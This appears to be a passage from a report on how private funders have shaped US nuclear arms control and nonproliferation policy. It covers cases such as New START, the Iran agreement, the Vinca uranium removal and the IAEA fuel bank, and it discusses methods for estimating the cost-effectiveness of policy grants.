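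Ploughshares coordinated the New START campaign, and Hewlett's grants made this possible. Hewlett gave general operating grants, which grantees described as rare in the field. Tax rules allow charities to use such grants for lobbying. One grantee used the money to employ a half-time communications officer, who handled its press work and recruited new organisations to the campaign. One of Hewlett's programme officers knew policymakers on Capitol Hill and passed on what she learned to other funders. Interviewees thought her contacts had contributed to the treaty's approval.

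This evidence is limited because most of it comes from people with a stake in the work. ORS Impact interviewed 35 people: fifteen grantees, seven of Hewlett's advisers and staff, four other funders, and nine experts and recognised leaders in the field. At least 26 of them had given or received money for this work or advised on it, and senators and their aides are not listed as a group. ORS Impact also analysed 720 reports by grantees and programme officers. Programme officers judged that over 80 percent of grants had met their targets, but ORS Impact doubts that grantees were candid, since admitting failure could jeopardise their next grant.

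The participants know how the campaign worked, and there is little reason to doubt them when they say that groups cooperated better in 2010 than before. They are less able to say why senators voted as they did. Many interviewees did not even know that Hewlett's money had allowed Ploughshares to run the campaign. ORS Impact concedes that Hewlett was unlikely to have been the sole reason for the treaty's approval but still calls the three-legged stool "a key factor" in securing it, which is more than interviews with participants can establish. In a later article, *The Legacy of a Philanthropic Exit*, Gienapp, Reisman and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose not to judge the programme by a narrow "success/failure" standard because world events had changed which of its goals were relevant or achievable.

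The treaty also won votes because military leaders supported it, as did Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee. Obama also promised roughly $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, which several of the thirteen Republicans who voted yes had wanted. Groups that hoped to shrink the arsenal therefore helped to win a treaty that came with a large increase in spending on maintaining it.

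Hewlett's other main goal in the Senate was approval of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for which it had many of the same grantees and the same campaign structure available. The Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999 and did not take it up again during the initiative. Some interviewees complained that Hewlett kept pursuing this goal after the political opportunity had passed. The campaign structure may well have helped when a president was pushing a treaty and the votes were within reach, but it could not create those conditions.

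Hewlett had set more than 100 policy targets in seven years, which ORS Impact thought was far too many for a programme of its size. The evaluation found one clear success outside the Senate, a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear power plants. The Carnegie Endowment led the negotiations, and the companies agreed to common principles on safety, the environment and nonproliferation. According to the evaluation, work on the code also discouraged some countries, which it does not name, from starting nuclear programmes by showing them how much a safe one would cost. In Turkey, Hewlett's grants strengthened an independent research centre, EDAM, which went on to advise the government on nuclear power. These projects involved no lobbying of Congress, and fewer others could claim credit for them, because Hewlett was the main funder of the work in Turkey and Brazil and interviewees called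 the code "unique" to it.

Ploughshares' *The New START treaty expired* (2026) lists what its grantees did when New START lapsed, including most of the kinds of activity the law allows. The Union of Concerned Scientists published a report, ReThink Media commissioned a poll, and a doctors' group in Washington state put up billboards. Win Without War asked its supporters to "Tell Congress" to choose peace over an arms race. That appeal would count as lobbying only if it referred to a bill or a specific proposal, and by then no treaty was before the Senate.

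### Ploughshares and the Iran agreement

ORS Impact reported in March 2015 that the groups that had worked together on New START used the same structure to support the nuclear talks with Iran. Four months later, the United States, Iran and five other countries agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

The campaign had an easier task this time because the agreement was not a treaty and did not need 67 senators. Congress had given itself the right to reject it, but supporters needed only 41 senators to block a vote on rejection, and they got 42 in September 2015. All 42 were Democrats or independents who sat with the Democrats, and a Democratic president was asking for their support. Supporters won even though a group set up by AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington, had reportedly planned to spend at least $20 million against the agreement, many times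 what Ploughshares could afford.

Ploughshares can pay for this kind of work because it is a public charity. According to the IRS letter, community foundations with the same status may make grants to other charities specifically for lobbying, if they count the money against their own lobbying limit. The Associated Press found from Ploughshares' annual report for 2015 that it had given $576,500 to J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group that campaigned for the agreement, and more than $281,000 to the National Iranian American Council. The Arms Control Association received $282,500, the Brookings Institution $225,000 and the Atlantic Council $182,500, though some of this money was for work on other nuclear subjects. National Public Radio (NPR) received $100,000 to help it report on the agreement and related issues.

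Few people outside the field noticed these grants until May 2016, when the *New York Times Magazine* published a profile of Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser. Rhodes described the experts and reporters who had backed the agreement as an "echo chamber" that repeated what the White House had given them to say, and he named Ploughshares as one of the outside groups the White House had used. Opponents of the agreement took this as a confession. Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, said NPR had refused to put him on the air while giving airtime to a supporter of the agreement.

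NPR replied that it had no record of Pompeo's requests and that Ploughshares, which had supported NPR's security coverage since 2005, set no conditions on its reporting. Ploughshares said foundations often pay for coverage of neglected subjects and that it had no influence over what journalists wrote. Rhodes answered that the White House had believed the arguments it was making.

The critics' complaint about J Street and the think tanks is fairly weak. Ploughshares had published the grants, J Street was open about its views, and the Arms Control Association had favoured negotiated limits on nuclear weapons for decades before it received money to support this agreement. The complaint about NPR is stronger, even if the grant changed no story. Listeners expect a news organisation to be neutral, and money from a funder that is campaigning for an agreement gives them a reason to doubt that neutrality.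 Ploughshares gained too little from the grant to justify the suspicion.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Because it was not a treaty, he did not need a vote in Congress, so the coalition that had protected the agreement there had no vote to block.

### The freeze and the ban treaty

New START and the Iran agreement both depended on the votes of a few senators. One other campaign tried to change policy by mobilising very large numbers of people, and another by mobilising many governments.

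In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace and church groups took up the idea, and within two years the nuclear freeze campaign had become one of the largest protest movements in American history. Perhaps a million people marched to Central Park in New York in June 1982. That autumn ten states voted on freeze measures, and all but Arizona approved them. In California the businessman Harold Willens led the state campaign and raised money for it.

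Current tax regulations treat voters as the legislature when they decide a ballot measure, so a charity that asks them to vote yes is lobbying directly. A charity with a $2 million budget could therefore spend its full $250,000 lobbying allowance on a ballot campaign, but only $62,500 on asking the same people to write to Congress.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. Many members evidently felt they could support both. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected its own version that October. The movement faded after Reagan's re-election in 1984, and there was never a freeze. The world had more than 56,000 nuclear weapons in 1981, by Ploughshares' count, and the total kept rising until 1986.

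The best argument for the freeze is that it influenced Reagan. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, credits public pressure with pushing Reagan, who had been hostile to arms control, towards the negotiations that produced the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Reagan softened his language in early 1984, over a year before Gorbachev took power, which fits Wittner's view. But the treaty came only after Gorbachev made concessions that no American movement could have obtained.

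The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in Australia in 2007, worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons, including Austria, Mexico and South Africa, to negotiate a treaty banning them, rather than wait for the nuclear powers. Norway, one of the campaign's early funders, hosted the first of three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war. In July 2017 countries at the United Nations adopted the treaty's text by 122 votes to 1, and ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. ICAN is also a Ploughshares grantee.

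American tax law was probably no obstacle to supporting this campaign. It treats a treaty as "legislation" once the president's representative begins negotiating it, and the United States boycotted the negotiations. A private foundation could therefore apparently have paid campaigners to lobby diplomats at the UN, though paying them to lobby a parliament to ratify the treaty would have been riskier.

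The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. ICAN therefore won a binding legal ban, which the freeze movement never did. However, the treaty binds only the states that join, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, as they believe the 1997 ban on landmines did for those weapons even in countries that stayed out of it. So far there is little sign of this in the arsenals. China's has grown from about 270 warheads when the UN adopted the treaty to about 620 now.

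## Private money inside government programmes

Campaigns try to change what officials want. Sometimes officials already want to do something but cannot pay for part of it, and a donor can cover that part.

The most direct way to put private money into a government programme is to give it to the agency, but American agencies are not free to accept it. An official who receives money on the government's behalf must normally pay it into the Treasury, where it stays until Congress decides how to spend it. In 2006 Congress made an exception for some of the Energy Department's work on securing nuclear material abroad. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the energy secretary may accept contributions from "any person", including a foreign government, if the secretary of state agrees. The money goes into a separate fund that the department can spend without another vote in Congress. The department must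 return anything it has not used within five years. Congress extended the exception to all the department's nonproliferation programmes in 2013 and removed its expiry date in 2023.

Donors can also give to an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and advises countries on running them safely, used to bar private contributions because it feared donors would gain undue influence. That changed in September 2001, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) helped launch the agency's Nuclear Security Fund.

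Other donors offer matching grants, which they pay only if governments also contribute. Some fund tasks that an agency says it has no authority to pay for. A donor can also run a pilot and hope that the state takes it over, as the US government did in 1988 with the seismic stations of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC).

NTI has used several of these methods. It began when the media owner Ted Turner saw a television report that Russia and the United States still kept large numbers of nuclear weapons ready for prompt launch. Charles Curtis, a former deputy energy secretary, suggested that Turner talk to Sam Nunn, who had left the Senate. Turner and Nunn commissioned a study of whether a private organisation could make a difference, and founded NTI in January 2001 with a promise of $250 million in Turner's AOL shares. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat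 Initiative* (2011), the plan was to give the money away over five years and then close. NTI committed about $35 million in its first year. Then the shares collapsed, and NTI would have had to wind down if new donors, including Carnegie and the investor Warren Buffett, had not funded it.

### The uranium at Vinca

The study that preceded NTI had already identified one place where private money might help, the Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences outside Belgrade. The institute had shut down its main research reactor in 1984 but still held 48.4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in fresh fuel. Fresh fuel has never been in a working reactor, so it is barely radioactive and a thief can handle it safely. The US government said there was enough uranium for two and a half bombs, while *Project Vinca* (Bleek 2003) says there was barely enough for one bomb of the simple kind that terrorists might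 build. The institute had few guards, and in the 1990s its director had let underpaid staff clock in and then leave for second jobs.

Bleek, then a graduate student at Harvard, interviewed the people involved, most of the officials anonymously. The officials had known about the uranium since the mid-1990s. The Clinton administration asked Russia, which had supplied the fuel, to take it back, but Russia said it had no law allowing this. No one in Washington wanted to give the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milosevic, something to bargain with, either. After Milosevic lost power in October 2000, Debra Cagan of the State Department began planning to remove the uranium. She turned to the department's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which exists for urgent jobs like this.

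The main obstacle was now Vinca's spent fuel. The site held more than two tonnes of it, much of it in a deteriorating storage pool. It was dangerous for the surrounding area but much less useful to a bomb-maker than the fresh fuel. Yugoslav officials would not give up the fresh fuel unless somebody also helped with the spent fuel, and the State Department said it had no authority to pay for that.

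NTI had already talked to a company about surveying the site, and Cagan had told it to "stay the hell away from Vinca". In July 2001 she called back to ask for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week. According to NTI's staff, Turner first asked why the government couldn't pay. Nunn explained the legal problem, and Turner agreed.

Talks in February 2002 showed how much the money mattered. State Department negotiators spent two days in Belgrade offering $700,000 for the fresh fuel, under orders not to discuss NTI's contribution, but reached no agreement. Days later Laura Holgate, an NTI vice president, arrived and promised the organisation's support, and the Serbian science minister agreed in principle. However, American officials had mentioned the possible NTI money to the Yugoslavs six months earlier, so the minister had good reason to hold out for it.

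The parties settled the final terms in July, after the Americans hinted that other aid depended on a deal and promised to organise a donors' conference for the rest of the clean-up. A plane flew the uranium from Belgrade airport to Russia on 22 August 2002, after 1,200 armed guards had protected the route to the airport while two decoy convoys took other roads.

NTI did not have the expertise to manage a nuclear clean-up, or any protection if something went wrong, so it gave its money to the IAEA to spend. Bleek's article lists the main payments and promises.

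| Payer | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Payment to the Yugoslav side for the fresh fuel | $720,000 |
| State Department | Transport casks and flight | $467,000 |
| State Department | Separating the uranium from the aluminium in the fuel | $912,000 |
| Energy Department | Diluting the uranium | about $400,000 |
| NTI | Spent fuel and closing the reactor | $5 million |
| IAEA | Spent fuel and closing the reactor | about $2 million |

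The American government's share comes to about $2.5 million, half of what NTI promised. UPI (2002) reported nearly $3 million from the State Department alone. An account on the IAEA's website credits NTI with paying to ship the fresh fuel, but the contracts Bleek describes show that the State Department paid.

### Whether the government could have paid

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Commits $5 Million To Help Secure Vulnerable Nuclear Weapons Material* (2002) reports Nunn's belief that the project would not have gone forward without NTI and quotes Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, calling NTI's efforts "critical". Both men had reason to give NTI generous credit for a success they shared, but the February talks support them on one point, that Belgrade would not have settled for $700,000.

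The extra money may not have had to be private. The State Department's disarmament fund can spend despite "any other provision of law", and officials later told Bleek that it could have paid for the spent fuel. They had worried that Congress would object to an environmental clean-up, that the fund was too small, and that other countries would expect the same. One official said the government could "absolutely" have done the job, but probably not in the time available. Cagan had cited a legal analysis to NTI, but other officials involved did not remember one.

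If those officials are right, NTI's $5 million replaced public money that the government could legally have spent, and only saved time. Time mattered at Vinca because a year's delay might have ended the deal. That summer two of the institute's scientists wrote to Belgrade newspapers to oppose the removal, and State Department officials thought the letters had little effect only because most of the country was on holiday.

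The missing legal analysis would help settle the question. If government lawyers had concluded in 2001 that the fund could not pay, NTI filled a real gap. The fund's accounts would also help, because a large unspent balance that year would suggest that officials preferred not to pay. The US government itself paid for a removal from Romania in September 2003, so it did not always need a private partner. The comparison is rough, and Bleek does not say whether Romania asked for anything as expensive as Yugoslavia did.

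### What the government did next

In May 2004 the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, a $450 million programme to retrieve highly enriched uranium from research reactors around the world and convert the reactors to safer fuel. USINFO's *U.S. Wants to Intensify Global Nuclear Security Efforts* (2004) lists the return of spent fuel among the programme's aims. That October Congress authorised the Energy Department to help close and decommission risky sites and to find other work for their staff. Vinca had wanted both kinds of help in 2002. By October 2008 the programme had removed enough highly enriched uranium for more than 40 bombs, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *GTRI* (2008).

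The law fits the gap at Vinca so closely that the case probably influenced the text, but Vinca is a weaker explanation for the programme as a whole. Washington and Moscow had been discussing the return of Soviet-supplied fuel since the late 1990s, and the attacks of September 2001 had made nuclear terrorism a much larger concern. It was also an election year, and Arms Control Association's *Abraham Announces Nuclear Initiative* notes that John Kerry, the likely Democratic candidate for president, had accused the Bush administration of being too lax. NTI's example may even have slowed Congress a little at first. At a meeting with congressional staff in late 2002, Holgate was astonished to hear senior officials from both departments say they already had all the authority and money they needed.

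The spent fuel stayed at Vinca for eight more years. UN News' *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead* reported that the project was still $25 million short after NTI and the European Commission had contributed. IAEA's *Serbian Spent Nuclear Fuel to Move to Russia* reports that Serbia gave $11 million and the United States $7 million to close that gap in 2009, with most of the rest coming from Russia, the IAEA and the Czech Republic. The last shipment reached Russia in December 2010. The project cost about $55 million, of which NTI paid 9 percent. The United States helped pay for removing the spent fuel, but only after the 2004 law had removed any doubt about its authority to do so.

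### Buffett's match and the fuel bank

NTI's largest project dealt with enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel. A plant that can make fuel can also make material for bombs, so it is better for nonproliferation if fewer countries have one. But a country that imports its fuel may worry that a supplier will cut it off for political reasons. Governments had discussed an international fuel reserve for decades without creating one.

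Buffett had told Nunn to bring him "a big idea", and Nunn suggested an IAEA-owned bank of low-enriched uranium, with enough for about three refuellings of a large reactor. Nunn announced the offer in Vienna in September 2006. Buffett would give $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) if IAEA member states contributed $100 million and the agency approved the bank, both within two years. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), Nunn had proposed that states match the gift dollar for dollar, but Buffett insisted on two to one.

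| Donor | Date of pledge | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | December 2007 | $49.54 million |
| Norway | February 2008 | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2008 | $10 million |
| European Union | December 2008 | up to €24.4 million |
| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10 million |

Georgia Tech's *The Nuclear Fuel Bank* noted after a year that the funding condition was still unmet. When the two years ran out, states had pledged about $65 million. Buffett extended the deadline by a year three times before the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions. Some members had feared that the bank would be used to deny them their own enrichment plants, so the rules let countries use it without giving up enrichment.

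Opening the bank took another nine years. Kazakhstan offered to host it, but the hosting agreement was not ready to sign until August 2015. Rauf (2015) blames the delay on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. There was also a dispute with supplier countries that wanted a veto over where their uranium went, which would have defeated the bank's purpose. The bank began operating in December 2019, thirteen years after Buffett's offer, with 90 tonnes of uranium.

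Buffett's $50 million was new money, since no government would have given it otherwise. It is less certain whether the match led governments to give. Norway's representative at the IAEA said the contribution was "not a difficult decision", and the Emirati ambassador said the bank suited a policy his country already had. Both governments might have given without a match, although nobody had raised such a sum in the decades before Buffett's offer. Budget papers that mentioned the match or its deadline would be good evidence that a government paid because of it. If the same governments cut their other voluntary payments to the IAEA in those years, they only moved public money from one purpose to another.

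Russia set up a reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, in March 2010, and the United States had one by August 2011, both before the offer produced one. These two remained under national control, and a country that distrusts Moscow or Washington might not want to rely on either, whereas the reserve that Buffett's money helped to create belongs to no single state.

### Has the bank stopped anyone enriching?

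The host plant said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that nobody had requested fuel from the bank since it opened. The bank is a form of insurance, so the lack of requests alone does not make it a failure. The better test is whether any country decided against building an enrichment plant because of it.

There is little sign that the IAEA's fuel bank has led countries to give up plans for enrichment. When the IAEA's board approved the agreement with Kazakhstan in 2015, Nunn and the State Department both said that the bank would give countries less reason to enrich, but the Arms Control Association's report of their statements names no country that had changed its plans. The United Arab Emirates has ruled out enrichment, but it supported the bank because of that policy, so the bank cannot be the cause. Interest in enrichment has continued.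 The MIT Center for International Studies reports that in October 2025 the White House backed a process leading to civilian enrichment in South Korea, a departure from earlier American policy.

The design also limits what the bank can do. The commercial market supplies more than 380 refuellings a year and, as of 2015, had capacity to spare, so few buyers had much reason to fear a shortage. A government that wants enrichment for prestige, or to keep the option of a bomb, will not change its mind because of three spare refuellings. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, argued more modestly that the bank removes the main excuse for building an enrichment plant. That could help diplomats expose a government's motives even if it does not change them. A cabinet paper or a negotiator's account that cited the bank as a reason not to enrich would be much stronger evidence.

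### Objections to private partners

Critics of these arrangements worry first about who is in charge. At Vinca a private organisation, NTI, became part of a negotiation over bomb material, which several State Department officials disliked. The department would not write NTI's money into its own agreement, so the Yugoslavs negotiated roughly parallel agreements with NTI and the US government. At the IAEA, Curtis and a colleague had passes to the board's meeting in 2010 but listened from an empty office, because some members might have felt NTI was intruding on the business of states. In both cases, though, governments kept the power to refuse. Cagan could tell NTI to stay away, and Buffett left the bank's location, structure and rules to the IAEA.

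Private gifts can also weaken a legislature's control of spending by letting officials do work that Congress has chosen not to fund. The State Department did at least disclose NTI's part in the Vinca deal the day after the shipment, and Congress then changed the law openly. The safeguards on direct gifts have since weakened. Until 2018 the Energy Department had to tell Congress about a gift within 30 days and then wait 15 days before spending it. Now it reports once a year, by the end of October, on the previous fiscal year, so Congress might not learn of a gift made at the start of October until almost thirteen months later.

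A match lets a donor influence how governments spend their own money. The American contribution to the fuel bank would have covered the full cost of about five deals like the one at Vinca, including the shares paid by NTI and the IAEA. Vinca itself was given priority over other sites. Energy Department officials who were working on a broader agreement to return Soviet-supplied fuel lost control of the site, and a State Department official later said that other countries' spent fuel was more urgent. Governments can decline a match, as most IAEA members did, but that option is a better safeguard for rich states with large budgets than for a small agency that has few other offers.

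Paying for one removal may also encourage other countries to raise their price. William Potter, a nonproliferation expert who had lobbied for years to get the uranium out of Vinca, told Bleek that a few million dollars was a bargain compared with the cost of a nuclear attack, and that countries eager to sell theirs would be a good problem to have.

Private donors do not always monitor closely how their money is spent. The fuel bank's uranium and equipment were to cost at least $130 million, the largest purchase in the IAEA's history, and the agency's auditor warned of high risks in 2011. In 2015 Rauf complained that the agency had not shown its board detailed plans and that the donors had not insisted on seeing them. He wanted NTI, the private partner, to join the donor governments in demanding full disclosure.

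### When governments cut back

NTI could not have moved the uranium without Cagan to negotiate, Armitage to overrule her opponents, and the IAEA to manage the clean-up. Donors who work inside government programmes depend on those programmes having money and staff, and since 2025 the US government has been cutting both.

In March 2025 Congress moved $185 million from nonproliferation to weapons in the budget of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads. Liang (2025), in *Congress Cuts NNSA Nonproliferation Budget*, puts the cut at 7.2 percent, which implies that the nonproliferation budget fell from about $2.57 billion to $2.38 billion. Before the department had divided up the smaller budget, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation forecast in an analysis that the cut would affect reactor conversion and the removal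 of nuclear material, which the government had expanded after Vinca.

The State Department has reorganised too. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reports a plan to cut the department's staff in the United States by 15 percent. In testimony to the Senate the following March, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary for arms control, called the department "leaner and more efficient" and put the combined annual budget of his offices at $9.1 billion. That total covers ten programmes and is presumably in large part military aid, so it does not show how much is spent on nonproliferation. A merger need not do harm if the specialists stay. But American arms control has relied on a "relatively small but key cadre" of government experts (Arms Control Association, *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*, 2025), so even a few departures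 could matter.

Outside researchers also lost the Pentagon's Minerva grants and most of the United States Institute of Peace in 2025. Minerva alone usually paid out more in a year than the nuclear funders' consortium has paid out in total.

Donors cannot replace sums like the $185 million cut, which is about four times what all private donors give to nuclear work in a typical year. They could legally use the Energy Department's gift fund to rescue a single project, and $5 million might still be enough to complete a deal like Vinca's. But Congress chose to move the money from nonproliferation to weapons, and a donor who made up the difference would be paying for that choice and might encourage Congress to repeat it.

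Donors could more easily employ some of the dismissed specialists. If each one costs a think tank $200,000 a year, the consortium's entire $10.2 million would employ about 50 for one year, leaving nothing for its other work. The specialists could go on doing research and advising Congress, and some might return to government under a later president, but until then they could not negotiate for the United States.

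## How funders choose policy grants and judge their results

A donor with $5 million could pay for another clean-up like the one at Vinca, employ 25 dismissed government specialists for a year, or fund research that might persuade Congress to spend its money differently. Some funders compare such options with a rough calculation before they decide.

### The arithmetic of a policy grant

A grant that changes how a government spends can move many times its own cost. Four quantities determine how much:

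*Expected public money redirected per grant dollar = Δp × B × v ÷ C*

C is the cost of the grant, and B is the public budget that the decision affects. Δp is the probability that the government adopts the proposal with the grant, minus the probability that it would have done so without it. v adjusts for how much better the new use of the money is than the old. It equals 1 if the old use did no good, 0.5 if the old use did half as much good per dollar, and 0 if the two are equally good.

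Funders can easily forget the value of what the money would otherwise have done, because they usually don't see that use. Abraham Rowe makes this point about people who try to influence other donors in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* (2025), and it applies equally to public budgets. Nunn-Lugar let the president transfer money from the Pentagon's existing funds, so the gain depended partly on what the Pentagon would otherwise have bought.

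Suppose a foundation pays $5 million for a research programme on a better way to spend a $500 million public budget. The probabilities below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the answer changes with them.

| Assumed change in the chance of adoption | Expected public money moved | Per grant dollar if v = 1 | Per grant dollar if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 percentage points | $25 million | $5.00 | $2.50 |
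| +0.5 percentage points | $2.5 million | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| −1 percentage point | −$5 million | −$1.00 | −$0.50 |

The grant looks excellent at 5 percentage points, but at half a point the donor would do better to pay for the work directly, if a private donor can do it at all. The grant breaks even at 1 point if the old use was worthless and at 2 points if it was half as good as the new one. Few people could say whether a research programme falls above or below break-even.

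A grant can also make a policy less likely to be adopted. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt warn in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that an early victory may alert opponents, and that a small reform may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem. Even a successful campaign can do harm if the policy makes things worse (v is negative). Founders Pledge gives the example of nuclear disarmament, which could leave the world worse off if states replaced their nuclear weapons with biological ones.

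Nobody can observe Δp, because a government either adopts a proposal or does not. Estimating it from past cases would take a very large sample. To show that grants had raised the adoption rate from 20 to 25 percent, a researcher would need about 1,100 funded proposals and as many similar unfunded ones (at the usual 5 percent significance level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect). Even Carnegie has made only a little over 620 nuclear grants of any kind since 1983.

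### When the grant only brings a decision forward

Often the government would have acted eventually, and the grant only saves time. The calculation then needs the probability that the grant speeds up the decision (q), the number of years saved (T) and the public budget per year (A):

*Expected gain per grant dollar = q × T × A × v ÷ C*

*Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman 2025) describes much the same method at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Its staff multiply the benefits per year by the years of benefits and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. By default, they assume that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years, with fewer years in busy fields and more in neglected ones. For a policy that a later government may reverse, they instead estimate how long the policy will last.

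The value of the grant depends heavily on how much sooner the decision comes. If the $500 million budget is spread over five years and the $5 million programme has a 20 percent chance of speeding up the decision, a gain of five years is worth $20 per grant dollar (with v at 1). A gain of four months, about what the foundations may have saved on Nunn-Lugar, is worth $1.33.

For Nunn-Lugar, Founders Pledge estimates that each philanthropic dollar moved $50 of public money. It puts the foundations' spending at $10 million and the US government's at $5 billion between 1992 and 2005, and gives the foundations 10 percent of the credit, a share it acknowledges is subjective. At 1 percent, the estimate would be $5. If the grants instead brought the law forward by four months, and the programme spent its money evenly over the period, they moved about $120 million, or $12 per dollar. Any of these would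 be a good return, but they differ by up to a factor of ten, even though historians have studied the case closely.

Funders must also divide the credit among themselves. According to Hickman, Coefficient Giving usually credits itself with a share of the benefits equal to its share of the costs, or makes a subjective estimate if it does not know what others spent. This stops several funders from each claiming the whole result, but it does not measure counterfactual impact. If a project needs both of its funders, the counterfactual impact of each is the whole result, unless a third funder would have stepped in.

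Coefficient Giving reviewed about 1,000 of its staff's predictions and found them slightly optimistic. Events that staff had given a 40 percent chance happened about 35 percent of the time. That is a good record of predicting outcomes that anyone can check later, but it does not show that staff can judge how much a grant changed the odds.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

No funder can estimate the value of every possible grant, so many first narrow the list of problems. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes three tests. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money and attention it gets from others, which matters because the first dollars in a field tend to do the most good. Tractability is whether more money could bring significant progress.

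In the formula, importance affects the value of what a government might do, and tractability is how much a grant can change the probability that the government does it. Neglectedness is only indirect evidence of tractability. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money, which suggests that an extra dollar would do more for tuberculosis. However, other donors may avoid a subject because they have tried it and failed. When a large funder leaves nuclear policy, the field becomes more neglected by definition, whether or not the remaining opportunities are good.

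Coefficient Giving now gives more weight to a cause's importance than it used to and somewhat less to its tractability, because it found tractability hard to predict. A cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. This approach suits nuclear policy, where a new president can change what is possible within months, but it also makes it harder to know when to stop funding a cause.

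### Impact multipliers for nuclear grants

Founders Pledge uses a more specific set of tests for nuclear grants, which it calls impact multipliers. These are features of the world that make one funding opportunity more effective than another. Founders Pledge reasons that their effects combine, so a grant with several should do far better than a grant with one.

The most distinctive multiplier is a preference for preventing the largest wars. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people. Founders Pledge cites an estimate that a war between India and Pakistan using 100 bombs of that size would kill 27 million people directly and could starve more than 250 million by cooling the climate. Scientists dispute the cooling, but on these figures a hundred times as many bombs could kill well over a thousand times as many people. A grant that stops a small nuclear war from growing could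 therefore be worth more than one that prevents a single explosion.

Founders Pledge also favours neglected strategies, work on the great powers, and advocacy that can shift government budgets. Finally, it recommends "robust diversification", which means combining grants that depend on different assumptions, so that if one proves wrong another grant may still succeed, and favouring work that would help even if deterrence failed. Together these rules led Founders Pledge to become interested in how to limit or end a nuclear war after the first weapon has gone off.

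### The objection of false precision

Critics of this approach say that multiplying guesses makes them seem more reliable than they are. If four estimates could each be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction, although some of the errors would usually cancel out. Multipliers can also overlap. The great powers have the largest military budgets, so a donor who gives a grant extra credit both for targeting the United States and for targeting a large budget may count the same advantage twice.

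This can happen even with a health grant whose benefits are measurable. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) works through a $350,000 project to validate a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff combined about ten estimates and got a return of 6,500 times the cost, well above their minimum of about 2,000. They found that the grant would still pass if any one estimate took its pessimistic value. But the return would fall to about 1,300, below the minimum, if three did so together: the chance of validation is 40 percent instead of 50, the countries that adopt the scanner have 10 percent of the lead burden instead of 20, and the scanner is given 5 percent of the credit instead of 10.

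Both organisations admit much of this. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* warns that models can undervalue policy change because it is hard to quantify, and its staff also consider a grantee's leadership and track record. Founders Pledge treats great-power status as a yes-or-no question, and says that funders "often simply do not know what would work best".

The objection is a good reason not to rank two nuclear grants whose estimates differ by a factor of three. Such estimates are more useful for rejecting poor grants. For example, a $5 million programme aimed at a $20 million budget would have to raise the chance of adoption by 25 percentage points to break even, and a donor who sees that figure may well fund something else.

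### Tracing a grant's contribution

An evaluator cannot observe what would have happened without a grant. Contribution analysis instead starts from the funder's own account of how the grant was supposed to work. For example, a study might convince a senator's staff, who brief the senator, who then amends a bill. The evaluator looks for evidence at each step, lists other possible causes of the result, and asks whether the grant still explains part of it. This method can show that a grant plausibly helped, but it cannot measure what percentage of the result was due to the grant.

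Evaluators who use process tracing examine a single decision in detail and consider what else could have produced each piece of evidence. A study published after a minister made a decision cannot have caused it, but earlier publication doesn't prove that a study had any effect. By contrast, if a law contains a sentence from a grantee's memo, somebody almost certainly used the memo.

*Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation of MacArthur's nuclear grants, includes three cases that show how much the evidence of grantees' influence can vary. In one, MacArthur's grantees spent years opposing a plant in South Carolina that was meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. In 2017 Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop building it, and the government closed the project the next year. Officials confirmed that outside experts had shaped the debate.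 But cost was probably the main cause, because the plant's expected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, and the Trump administration, which made the final decision, resisted much of what the grantees wanted.

The grantees have a better claim to credit for the money Congress provided for research on low-enriched fuel for naval reactors, which now use weapons-usable uranium. They had proposed such research as a first step towards converting submarines. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019, although naval officials resisted the idea. Congressional staff confirmed the grantees' influence, and no rival explanation is as obvious as a $30 billion bill.

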